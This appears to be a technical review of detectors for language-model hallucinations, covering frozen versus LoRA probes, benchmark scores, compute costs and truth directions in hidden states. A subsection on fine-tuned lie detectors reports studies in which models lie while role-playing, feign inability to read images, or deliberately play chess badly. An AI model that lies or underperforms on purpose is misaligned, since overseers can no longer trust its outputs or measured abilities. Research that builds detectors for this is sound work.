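Kapoor and colleagues tested the detectors on MMLU questions, first with the answer options and then without them. With the options, the frozen probe beat detectors that had no correctness labels. When the model had to write its own answer, detectors needed LoRA to perform well, and the LoRA version with a written prompt did best. The paper gives these scores only in charts.

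They conclude that frozen features are usually insufficient. That may be too strong, because their frozen probe seems to have been weak. On open-ended questions, it did about as well as a classifier trained on general-purpose text embeddings, which contain nothing specific to the model.

Another experiment suggests that LoRA helps the detector judge the answer itself. Kapoor and colleagues retrained the prompted LoRA detector after replacing the model's answers with incorrect options but keeping the original labels, so the detector could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It did about as well as the frozen probe and much worse than the LoRA detector trained on the real answers. The frozen probe may also have learned only which questions the model tended to get wrong, although it could have reached the same score in some other way.

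A penalty on changes to the model's predictions reduced the average calibration error across the six models from 29.9 to 10.8 percentage points. AUROC changed much less, from 0.702 to 0.716.

### Linear and LoRA probes on long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on long answers that models wrote about topics such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet checked names, dates and other details by searching the web, and labeled them as hallucinated if it found them to be false or couldn't verify them.

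The linear probe gives every token $i$ a probability $p_i$. The LoRA probe does the same but also trains adapters in all the layers below it. Both use this loss, to which the LoRA probe adds a penalty for changing the model:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log loss from logistic regression, $y$ is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported, and $s$ is a labelled phrase. The first sum treats each token separately, with ten times the weight on tokens inside labelled phrases. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each phrase. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, so the probe shouldn't have to flag "born". During training, $\omega$ rises gradually from 0 to 1.

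For the two Llama models below, the training data was about 25,000 answers from five models. It did not include HealthBench (medical questions) or MATH (mathematics problems). Each probe was tested on answers its own model wrote before any fine-tuning. The "no labels" columns show the best score from perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy. All scores are AUROCs.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: no labels | Linear | LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B: no labels | Linear | LoRA |
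|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| LongFact++ | 0.747 | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.739 | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The next table shows the share of hallucinations detected when the probe wrongly flags 10% of correct items:

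| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: linear | LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B: linear | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.588 | 0.680 | 0.645 | 0.723 |
| LongFact++ | 0.621 | 0.705 | 0.697 | 0.779 |
| HealthBench | 0.584 | 0.680 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
| TriviaQA | 0.765 | 0.906 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| MATH | 0.574 | 0.691 | 0.688 | 0.648 |

LoRA raised AUROC by a useful 0.033 to 0.040 on the three sets of long answers, but the linear probe accounts for most of the gain over the label-free methods. The label-free methods are stronger on short answers and mathematics, and for Llama-3.1-8B the best of them beats the linear probe on both.

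The TriviaQA scores are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. Obeso and colleagues had each model answer every question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This removed the uncertain cases, while Servedio and colleagues' much harder test contained only uncertain cases.

The long-answer test is also easier than normal use in that it scores only the phrases Claude had picked out, so false alarms on the words between them don't count.

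Claude's labels contain a fair number of errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In texts with 904 deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged phrases. A LoRA probe could score higher by learning Claude 4 Sonnet's labelling habits. But when a different Claude model labelled 224 of the test answers, the scores rose by about 0.01, so the probes probably hadn't learned habits specific to Sonnet.

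The choice of layer is a more serious concern. Both probes read a layer about 95% of the way up the model, and Kapoor et al. used the last layer. Lee et al. and Rathmayr et al. found that probes on a frozen model score 0.02 to 0.08 AUROC lower at the last layer than at a middle one. That difference is about as large as LoRA's advantage, so a frozen-model probe on a better layer might have closed much of the gap.

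Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) provide some evidence against this explanation in *RAGognizer*. They measured how well the middle layer separates hallucinated tokens from other tokens in answers based on documents. For Llama-2-7B, training LoRA adapters jointly with a small neural network raised AUROC from 0.789 to 0.896. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone brought no such improvement, so the gain seems to come from the labels for hallucinated tokens.

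Training a model to give its verdict in words worked much less well on long answers. Obeso and colleagues asked each Llama model whether a sentence from its own answer contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models with LoRA to answer "yes" or "no" correctly helped only marginally. Kapoor and colleagues got their best results with a similar method, but on short answers.

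### What LoRA does to the answers

Unlike a linear probe, LoRA adapters can change what the model writes if they stay switched on while it answers. Obeso and colleagues measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B with two kinds of penalty. One penalises the adapted model for predicting text poorly, and the other penalises any difference between its predictions and the original model's (the KL divergence). In the table, the number after each penalty is its share of the total loss. "Preferred" is how often GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model's answers over the original's, where 50% means no change in quality.

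| Detector | KL divergence | Preferred | MMLU accuracy | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, text prediction, 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, text prediction, 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL divergence, 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL divergence, 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

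The earlier LoRA scores come mostly from the setting in the third row, which makes the model's answers clearly worse. The setting in the last row is the better choice because it keeps about 90% of LoRA's advantage over the linear probe with no measurable loss in answer quality.

A developer can also switch the adapters off while the model generates an answer, then switch them on and run the answer through the model to check it. This leaves the original model's answers unchanged, but each one needs an extra pass. Kapoor and colleagues likewise used separate sets of weights for answering and for estimating confidence.

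The change in behaviour is sometimes welcome. Obeso and colleagues noticed that some lightly penalised models became more cautious. For instance, after naming the wrong referee for a match, an adapted Llama-3.3-70B added that it couldn't confirm the name. This evidence is anecdotal and comes only from probes on the final layer.

Ridder and colleagues changed the answering model on purpose. Their training data consists of questions about recent events, half of them paired with documents that don't contain the answer. After joint training, Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate fell from 57.0% to 13.3%. Some of the reduction came from the model declining to answer more often, on 45.2% of prompts instead of 23.0%. But the rate also fell on prompts whose documents contained the answer, from 43.0% to 15.5%. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, hallucinated on only 5.6% of prompts before training and 3.6% after.

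Even with a LoRA probe, acting on the warnings can block many correct answers. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The accuracy of the answers the model completed rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. By those figures, the system blocked about 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones.

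### Does the advantage survive on new material?

The HealthBench results are the best evidence that LoRA's advantage can hold on questions unlike those in the training data. The probes were not trained on HealthBench questions, yet the advantage was about the same as on LongFact. However, both tests use long factual answers labelled by the same process. MATH differs more from the training data. There, the advantage remained for Llama-3.1-8B but not clearly for Llama-3.3-70B, for which LoRA raised AUROC by 0.011 but lowered recall. The test has only 500 problems, so neither of these two changes means much.

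Kapoor and colleagues also trained detectors on multiple-choice questions and tested them on open-ended ones. The frozen probe transferred poorly, while the prompted LoRA detector beat even a frozen probe trained on open-ended questions. However, the subject matter was similar in both formats, and the weakness of the frozen probe affects this comparison too.

A larger change can undo most of a fine-tuned detector's lead. Ridder and colleagues ran several detectors on three sets of answers based on documents. These are AUROCs for individual tokens:

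| Detector | Training data | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | RAGTruth | 0.956 | 0.610 | 0.690 |
| RAGognizer (Qwen3-4B) | RAGognize | 0.903 | 0.933 | 0.770 |
| Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe (Llama-3.1-8B) | Long answers and trivia | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.764 |

LettuceDetect's score drops by 0.27 to 0.35 outside RAGTruth. RAGognizer, Ridder and colleagues' own method, transfers almost perfectly to RAGTruth but not to HDM-Bench. The third detector, a LoRA probe, learned to compare answers with facts about the world, whereas these tests measure whether the documents support the answers. The mismatch is especially severe on RAGognize, whose facts are too recent for the models to have learned. When Ridder and colleagues tested popular-knowledge questions without any documents, the LoRA probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.723 for whole answers,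 while LettuceDetect scored 0.309.

The comparison doesn't include an ordinary frozen probe trained on the same data as any of these detectors. So it shows that fine-tuned detectors can transfer badly, but not whether a frozen probe would transfer better.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, that fine-tuning helped models recognise particular patterns of hallucination but didn't generalise reliably to other data. They used a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of accurate and altered texts in English and Chinese.

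### What trained confidence measures

A detector could do well on questions similar to its training data by learning which kinds of question the model gets wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They used LoRA and a linear probe on the final layer. The training and test questions came from different categories, such as different branches of medicine.

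They compared the model's confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are on a single option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A detector that follows consistency will miss this error.

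Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the average correlation was 0.73. The average hides a large difference between subjects. For Qwen3.5-9B, these were the correlations of trained confidence with each quantity:

| Training and test subject | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
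| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

In arithmetic, the test was easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication. In medicine, the test categories included ophthalmology, which is much less similar to the training data than easy multiplication was in arithmetic. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more than accuracy when Yax and colleagues tested them on medicine or general science. Across individual questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

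The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and learned their accuracy on individual training questions only later. In medicine and general science, what they learned about their accuracy didn't carry over to the test set.

Consistency is a reasonable signal for a detector to use, since a model that knows a subject well is usually right when it is confident. But a detector that relies on consistency may not learn to recognise confident mistakes, even when it is trained on labels of right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy probes have the same weakness.

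These results apply to multiple-choice questions and to confidence estimated before the answer. Yax and colleagues did not train a probe on a frozen model. When they moved the LoRA probe to the middle layer, the average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the close match with accuracy in arithmetic largely disappeared. A late layer may therefore be better for a LoRA probe, even though it is usually worse for a probe on a frozen model.

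### Fine-tuned lie detectors

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar material. The study counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. In one example, a model gives the right answer about a celebrity's criminal conviction, then denies the conviction when it plays the family's publicist. Hallucinations usually don't fit this definition, because a model that invents a birthday has no true belief to contradict. The labelling rules also exclude honest mistakes.

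Hopkins and colleagues used LoRA to train Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied, with about 5,000 examples in each training set. They trained on half of the types of lie and tested on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than asking the model. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and more varied training data didn't help with new types of lie.

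Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. Training on models that pretended they couldn't read pictures made of text helped detect models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Noisy labels may also have contributed, since a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

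The results include no hidden-state probes, so they aren't evidence in favour of frozen detectors. They do show that a detector can score 0.95 on familiar cases and still perform poorly on new ones, which could easily happen with hallucinations too.

### When is fine-tuning worth it?

There is no good evidence that LoRA helps when only a few dozen labels are available. Park and colleagues tested it with 32 or 64 labelled answers, and it did no better than a single trained vector. Kapoor and colleagues tried between 200 and 20,000 labels and found that about 1,000 were enough to beat prompting and sampling, with little further improvement after 5,000, but they don't report how many LoRA needs to beat a frozen probe. On long answers, Obeso and colleagues got improvements of 0.04 to 0.06 on LongFact with three smaller training sets. Each set had only 2,000 answers from one model, but each answer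 contained many labelled phrases.

The best choice of detector also depends on the form of the answer. For multiple-choice questions, a frozen probe may be good enough. For long factual answers, a LoRA probe is the more accurate choice, provided the developer penalises changes to the model's predictions or runs the adapted copy separately. For answers based on documents, a fine-tuned text checker is a strong option if its labels come from similar documents and tasks.

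Published scores are a poor basis for choosing between a frozen probe and a LoRA probe if the detector will be used on material that differs much from its training data. A developer can instead train both on the same labels, choose the best layer for each, and compare them on a few hundred labelled answers from the new material. If the LoRA probe is no more accurate there, the frozen probe is preferable because it leaves the model's answers unchanged.

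## What does each approach cost?

A linear probe on the generator is the detector that takes the least computation to run. It adds almost nothing to the computation needed to generate an answer, whereas sampling ten more answers can triple it. But probes and fine-tuned detectors both learn from labelled answers, and when a developer has to pay for the labels, freezing the model often saves very little money.

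### Computation for one answer

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, so it needs about 8,200 operations, roughly two million times fewer.

A rank-16 LoRA adapter on one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters. Adapting all seven weight matrices in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers takes about 42 million, only 0.5% of the model's total. If the developer keeps the adapters off while the model answers, the whole model has to run a second time with them on, which adds more computation than the adapters themselves.

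Suppose Llama-3.1-8B reads an 800-token prompt and writes a 200-token answer. At 16 billion operations per token, this takes 16 trillion operations. The table shows what each detector adds, ignoring the computation for attention between tokens, which is small at this length.

| Detector | Added operations | Relative to the answer | Added time | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the generator | 8,200 | Almost nothing | 1 to 13 ms | 16 KB |
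| Linear probe on a 3B observer | 6 trillion | 38% | 60 to 198 ms for 3B to 14B | 6 GB |
| LoRA detector, left on while answering | 0.08 trillion | 0.5% | Little | 0.08 GB |
| LoRA detector, second pass | 16 trillion | 100% | About 500 ms for 8,000 tokens | 0.2 GB |
| Fine-tuned text checker (396 million parameters) | 0.8 trillion | 5% | 81 ms | 0.8 GB |
| Ten more sampled answers | 32 trillion | 200% | Seconds | 0.3 GB |

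The times come from different hardware and text lengths, so only large differences between them are meaningful. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that reading hidden states from every layer and applying a linear probe takes under 0.7 ms on models with up to 70 billion parameters. That probe predicts tool use, but the operations are the same. A more elaborate probe in *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) added 12.6 ms to about 640 ms of generation on Qwen3-14B. The observer and text-checker times are from Rathmayr and colleagues.

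The number of operations is a poor guide to how long a user waits, because a GPU processes a whole text in one pass but generates one token at a time, with another pass through the weights for each. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* gives 5 to 50 ms per token as typical, so generating 200 tokens takes 1 to 10 seconds. A LoRA detector's second pass needs as many operations as generating the answer did, but takes only a small fraction of the time. A server can generate ten samples in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

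Some published figures for the compute or time needed to read hidden states look wrong. *HalluSAE* (2026) counts probing every layer as equivalent to 7.2 ordinary forward passes in total. It also counts a linear layer with 100 inputs as half a forward pass, though that layer needs only about 200 operations, so the figures may reflect a slow implementation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 9.6 ms per prompt for extracting states, after a one-time load of 15.6 seconds. But dividing 15.6 seconds by their 1,634 TruthfulQA answers gives about 9.5 ms, and a note to their timings mentions a disk load, so the 9.6 ms is probably the time needed to read saved states, not to run Llama-3.3-70B.

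### Can a LoRA detector skip the second pass?

While generating, a model stores two vectors per token at each layer, called the key and the value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them when later tokens attend to earlier ones. LoRA adapters change the keys and values, so a LoRA detector can't reuse the stored ones and has to process the prompt and answer again.

*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by switching the adapter on only after the answer, when the model processes a short instruction and generates the verdict. With 250-token prompts and 256-token answers, the check was 2 to 7 times faster than with ordinary LoRA. With the longest prompts, it was over 20 times faster for most of the seven models tested.

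An activated adapter that rates an answer's certainty from 0 to 9 had an average error of 0.49, compared with 0.50 for ordinary LoRA. Both adapters learned to match ratings from another calibration method about equally well, but these errors don't measure how well either detects hallucinations. Because the activated adapter leaves the answer's own hidden states unchanged, it can't replace a LoRA probe that scores each token, such as Obeso and colleagues'.

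Reusing the original model's stored keys and values with an ordinary adapter is riskier. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026), reuse cut the wait for the first token from 486 to 30 ms with 8,000-token contexts, but accuracy on school mathematics fell by 4.6 percentage points with one adapter and 0.8 with another trained from a different random start.

### How much does a probe save over sampling?

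*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes need about a tenth of the computation of repeated generation. Its models act as judges, which compare two answers and choose the better one. A linear probe, trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts, estimates whether each verdict is right. The main alternative generates ten verdicts and measures how often they agree. The tenfold difference comes from the number of verdicts, so it would be fivefold if the alternative used five.

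The probe, which takes less compute, was also better calibrated on material like its training data. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on questions with a correct answer, the probe's probabilities were off by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for a majority vote. But the probe wasn't good at picking out wrong verdicts on JudgeBench, a benchmark it wasn't trained on. Its AUROC there was 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, similar to semantic entropy's 0.54 to 0.67.

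The savings can be larger for long answers, where Han and colleagues put them at up to 100 times.

Sampling extra answers doesn't reliably make detection more accurate. *OpenHalDet* compares detectors on models' own answers, using five extra answers for each sampling method. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to question-answering datasets, SAPLMA averaged an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.760 for perplexity, which needs only one answer, and 0.737 for the best sampling method. Sampling did better on Qwen3-14B's mathematics answers, where comparing the wording of the samples scored 0.824 and SAPLMA scored 0.772, but asking the model to evaluate its own answer scored 0.819 with much less computation.

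### Running a detector on a consumer GPU

For a small team, memory can matter more than speed. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight. Aiersilan compressed three models of about this size to 4 bits, which reduced the weights of each to between 4.5 and 5.5 GB and let each run on a single 8 GB consumer GPU. The experiments took 4 to 8 hours in total, mostly for sampling.

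Linear probes on these compressed models scored 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval, but this was a supplied-answer test. A simple measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention scored 0.87 to 0.94, so the false answers may differ from the true ones in obvious ways, such as length. The sampling methods never scored above 0.541 on any dataset, but supplied-answer tests put them at a disadvantage. The study is good evidence that probes can work on compressed models, but it doesn't show that they beat sampling. It also doesn't show how much compression reduces accuracy, because Aiersilan didn't test the uncompressed models.

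Rathmayr and colleagues lost accuracy when they ran a model at the wrong precision, so a developer who compresses a model should also refit its probe.

### Getting hidden states out of a serving system

Research code can easily return hidden states. But companies usually serve models through engines such as vLLM, which process many users' requests together and keep most hidden states only briefly.

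In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how much copying out hidden states from every layer slows inference. The fastest method using Hugging Face's standard outputs added 29% to the running time on average. With a plug-in for vLLM, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second. The researchers' own tool, which copies states in the background, added about 2% in batch runs and 6% in live serving.

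A probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs only 8 KB per token, compared with about 260 KB for all 32 layers, so most of this copying is avoidable. But engines also save time by recording a sequence of GPU operations and replaying it, and ordinary code for reading a layer doesn't run during replay. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a tool that runs probes inside vLLM but has to turn replay off. Khatri hasn't measured how much this slows generation on a GPU. The tool also supports only one minor version of vLLM, so upgrading the engine can break the detector.

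Worse, a probe can be run on the wrong vector without producing an error. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer returns two vectors whose sum is the hidden state. The first is only the feed-forward contribution, $f$ in the earlier notation. A probe given $f$ instead of $h$ still returns a score, but the score is meaningless. Khatri guards against this by checking that vLLM and Hugging Face give matching states for the same text.

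vLLM now has an extraction feature of its own. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, calculates that four layers of states for 8,000 tokens take up 268 MB, which is too much to send back with the answer, so vLLM writes them to a file. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* documentation, users have to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces. Saving files is convenient for collecting training data, but awkward for stopping an answer partway.

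Fine-tuned text checkers avoid all of this because they need only the text.

### Training and upkeep

| Detector | Labels | Training | When the generator changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the generator | Answers like the generator's own | One pass over the answers, then seconds of fitting | Refit, then test on new answers |
| Probe on an observer | Answers from one or more generators | The same, using the observer | Keep the probe, but recheck the threshold |
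| LoRA detector | The same as for a probe | Several passes, with backpropagation | Retrain if it adapts the generator |
| Fine-tuned text checker | Answers with unsupported passages marked | Six passes for LettuceDetect | Keep the checker, but recheck the threshold |
| Repeated sampling | Only for the threshold and testing | None | Recheck the threshold |

Storage during training depends on how many hidden states the developer keeps. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes storing the hidden states from 32 layers for 96 tokens, which takes 24 MB per answer. At that rate, 2,000 answers take about 50 GB. Keeping only one layer's state at the last token takes 16 MB for all 2,000 answers.

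Refitting a probe after a model update takes little work if the developer has kept the labelled texts, because the new model can read them to produce new hidden states and the labels are still correct. However, the texts contain the old model's mistakes, so the developer needs to label answers from the new model to find out whether the probe catches that model's mistakes. Radharapu and colleagues warn that further training of a judge may make its probe out of date, and Khatri gives the same warning about changes to prompt templates and subject matter.

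Thresholds may need resetting for a different task even if no model changes. Kovács and Recski found that, at a threshold of 0.5, 90% of LettuceDetect-large's flags on business descriptions were right, but only 64% on summaries and 66% on answers to questions. In the RAGTruth test set, about 64% of the business descriptions contain hallucinations, compared with about 20% of the other responses. The reported figures imply that LettuceDetect-large wrongly flags about 17% of correct business descriptions and 9% of other correct responses. Its flags on business descriptions are right more often only because hallucinations are so common there.

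If only the base rate has changed, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a developer can correct a calibrated probability $p$ without retraining:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the base rate was 35% in training and is now 10%. A score of 0.5 then means a 17% chance of hallucination, and only a score of 0.83 means an even chance. The correction assumes that hallucinated and correct answers each still look like they did in training. It also requires an estimate of the new base rate. Labelling 225 randomly chosen answers would give an estimate with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

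A change in base rate may explain the one benchmark where Radharapu and colleagues' probes were badly calibrated. On RewardBench, the probes for all six of their standard (non-mixture) judges did worse than the confidence the judges stated in words. Radharapu and colleagues say that probes are conservative, but a probe that had learned the error rate of its training material would also underestimate the judges' accuracy, because judges are right more often on RewardBench than on most of that material.

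### When labels cost more than computing

Suppose a person takes two minutes to check an answer and earns $30 an hour, so each label costs $1. A GPU costs $2 an hour and sustains 100 trillion operations a second. (These numbers are invented.) The developer labels 2,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long with its prompt, from an 8-billion-parameter model:

- The labels cost $2,000.
- A probe needs one pass over the answers, which takes 320 seconds and costs $0.18.
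- A LoRA detector needs, say, three rounds of training, each costing three times as much as a plain pass. This takes 48 minutes and costs $1.60.

Freezing the model saves $1.42 on a $2,000 project. If LoRA reached the same accuracy with 10% fewer labels, it would save $200, but the studies of LoRA detectors don't report whether it can.

The LoRA detector's second pass costs about $89 per million answers, so it would have to check around 22 million answers before these passes cost as much as the labels.

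Labels are especially expensive when only experts can check the answers or when hallucinations are rare. Finding 100 hallucinated answers takes about 200 labels if half the answers are hallucinated, but 2,000 if only 5% are. Automatic labeling costs less. A program can grade trivia answers against a reference list for almost nothing. For long answers, Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search, which got some labels wrong.

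Freezing the model saves more when the labels already exist and there are many answers to check, or when a developer wants several detectors on one model. Ten linear probes can share the hidden states from a single pass and together need about 82,000 operations per answer. Ten ordinary LoRA detectors, each with its own second pass, would need 160 trillion operations.

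## Does a detector trained on one kind of question work on another?

A detector usually loses accuracy when the questions change, and it can drop to the level of guessing. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on true and false answers supplied with TruthfulQA. It classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gets 50%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same answers raised the average on the other datasets only to 56.5%, and gave 79.5% on TruthfulQA. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 63% on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

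Researchers disagree about why a probe trained on one kind of question can fail on another. Some think that hidden states contain one general direction for truth, and that a probe trained on narrow material misses it. Others think that each kind of task has its own direction and that no general one exists.

### Evidence for one direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for a general direction. The paper uses sets of simple statements, each set with a fixed template, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Its probes take the hidden state of a LLaMA-2 model at the full stop. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, even though the two sets have almost no topic or wording in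 common.

They do share one possible clue, because true statements are often more probable as text. For the Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gives it is 0.95. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained another probe on text unrelated to facts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This probe worked on the Spanish words but did worse than chance on negated statements, where the false version is often the more probable one ("The city of Paris is not in France"). The truth probes must therefore have picked up something besides the probability of the text.

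The direction also affects the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark computed the mean-difference direction, from false to true, using statements about cities and their negations. They then added it to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states as the model judged false Spanish translations. This closed 85% of the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements. Adding the direction from logistic regression closed only 33%.

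*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how such a direction could arise. If true statements tend to appear near true ones, and false statements near false ones, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the preceding statements are true. The paper's one-layer model, trained on artificial text with this property, first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

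### What "not" does to a probe

Negation is an awkward case for the idea of a single direction. Marks and Tegmark found that statements about cities and their negations separated along roughly perpendicular directions in a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain this with two directions. One, $t_G$, distinguishes true from false in every statement. The other, $t_P$, reverses when the statement contains "not":

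$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, $p$ is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones, and $\mu$ is the average hidden state for statements of that form. Going from false to true moves the hidden state by $2(t_G + t_P)$ in ordinary statements and by $2(t_G - t_P)$ in negated ones. How well a mean-difference probe carries over from the first to the second depends on

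$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe still works on negated statements. If they are equally long, its accuracy on negated statements is at chance, and if $t_P$ is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes transferred better after training on statements together with their opposites.

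The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* attributes 38% of the variance related to truth to $t_P$ at layer 7, and only 9% to $t_G$. At layer 12 each accounts for about a third, and in later layers $t_G$ accounts for more. As the formula predicts, probes trained on ordinary statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10, then transferred well from the middle layers. At layer 8 the same kind of probe was almost perfect on ordinary statements, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the problem.

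Bürger and colleagues used six sets of statements, each on a single topic, and negated versions of all six, according to *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). Bürger and colleagues report that a classifier trained on simple statements like these was also 93.8% accurate on 52 scenarios in which a model might lie. The transfer is impressive, but they define lying as knowingly producing a false statement, so the result may not carry over to hallucinations.

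### Evidence for many directions

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on models' own answers to ten datasets. They first looked for the best token to read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford", and the words after it don't affect whether the answer is right. A probe on the last token of the exact answer did better than one at the end of the text in all six combinations below. (Winobias asks which person a pronoun refers to. Both models are instruction-tuned, and the scores are AUROCs.)

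| Detector | Mistral-7B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the text | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

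The gain over the last token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. The first row uses no probe, only the model's raw output score for the least certain token of the answer. Finding the exact answer requires an extra step, for which Orgad and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model. Essays and biographies have no single exact answer to find.

They then tested each probe on the nine datasets it hadn't seen, and replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but that means little because a probe that got everything backwards would also have scored above 0.5. A probe from another dataset is only worth using if it beats the baseline in the first row of the table, which for Mistral-7B is 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on maths, and transferred probes rarely beat it.

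Probes transferred mostly between tasks that need similar skills. They transferred among three datasets that test recall of facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles), and among three that test common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truth in several ways, depending on the skill involved.

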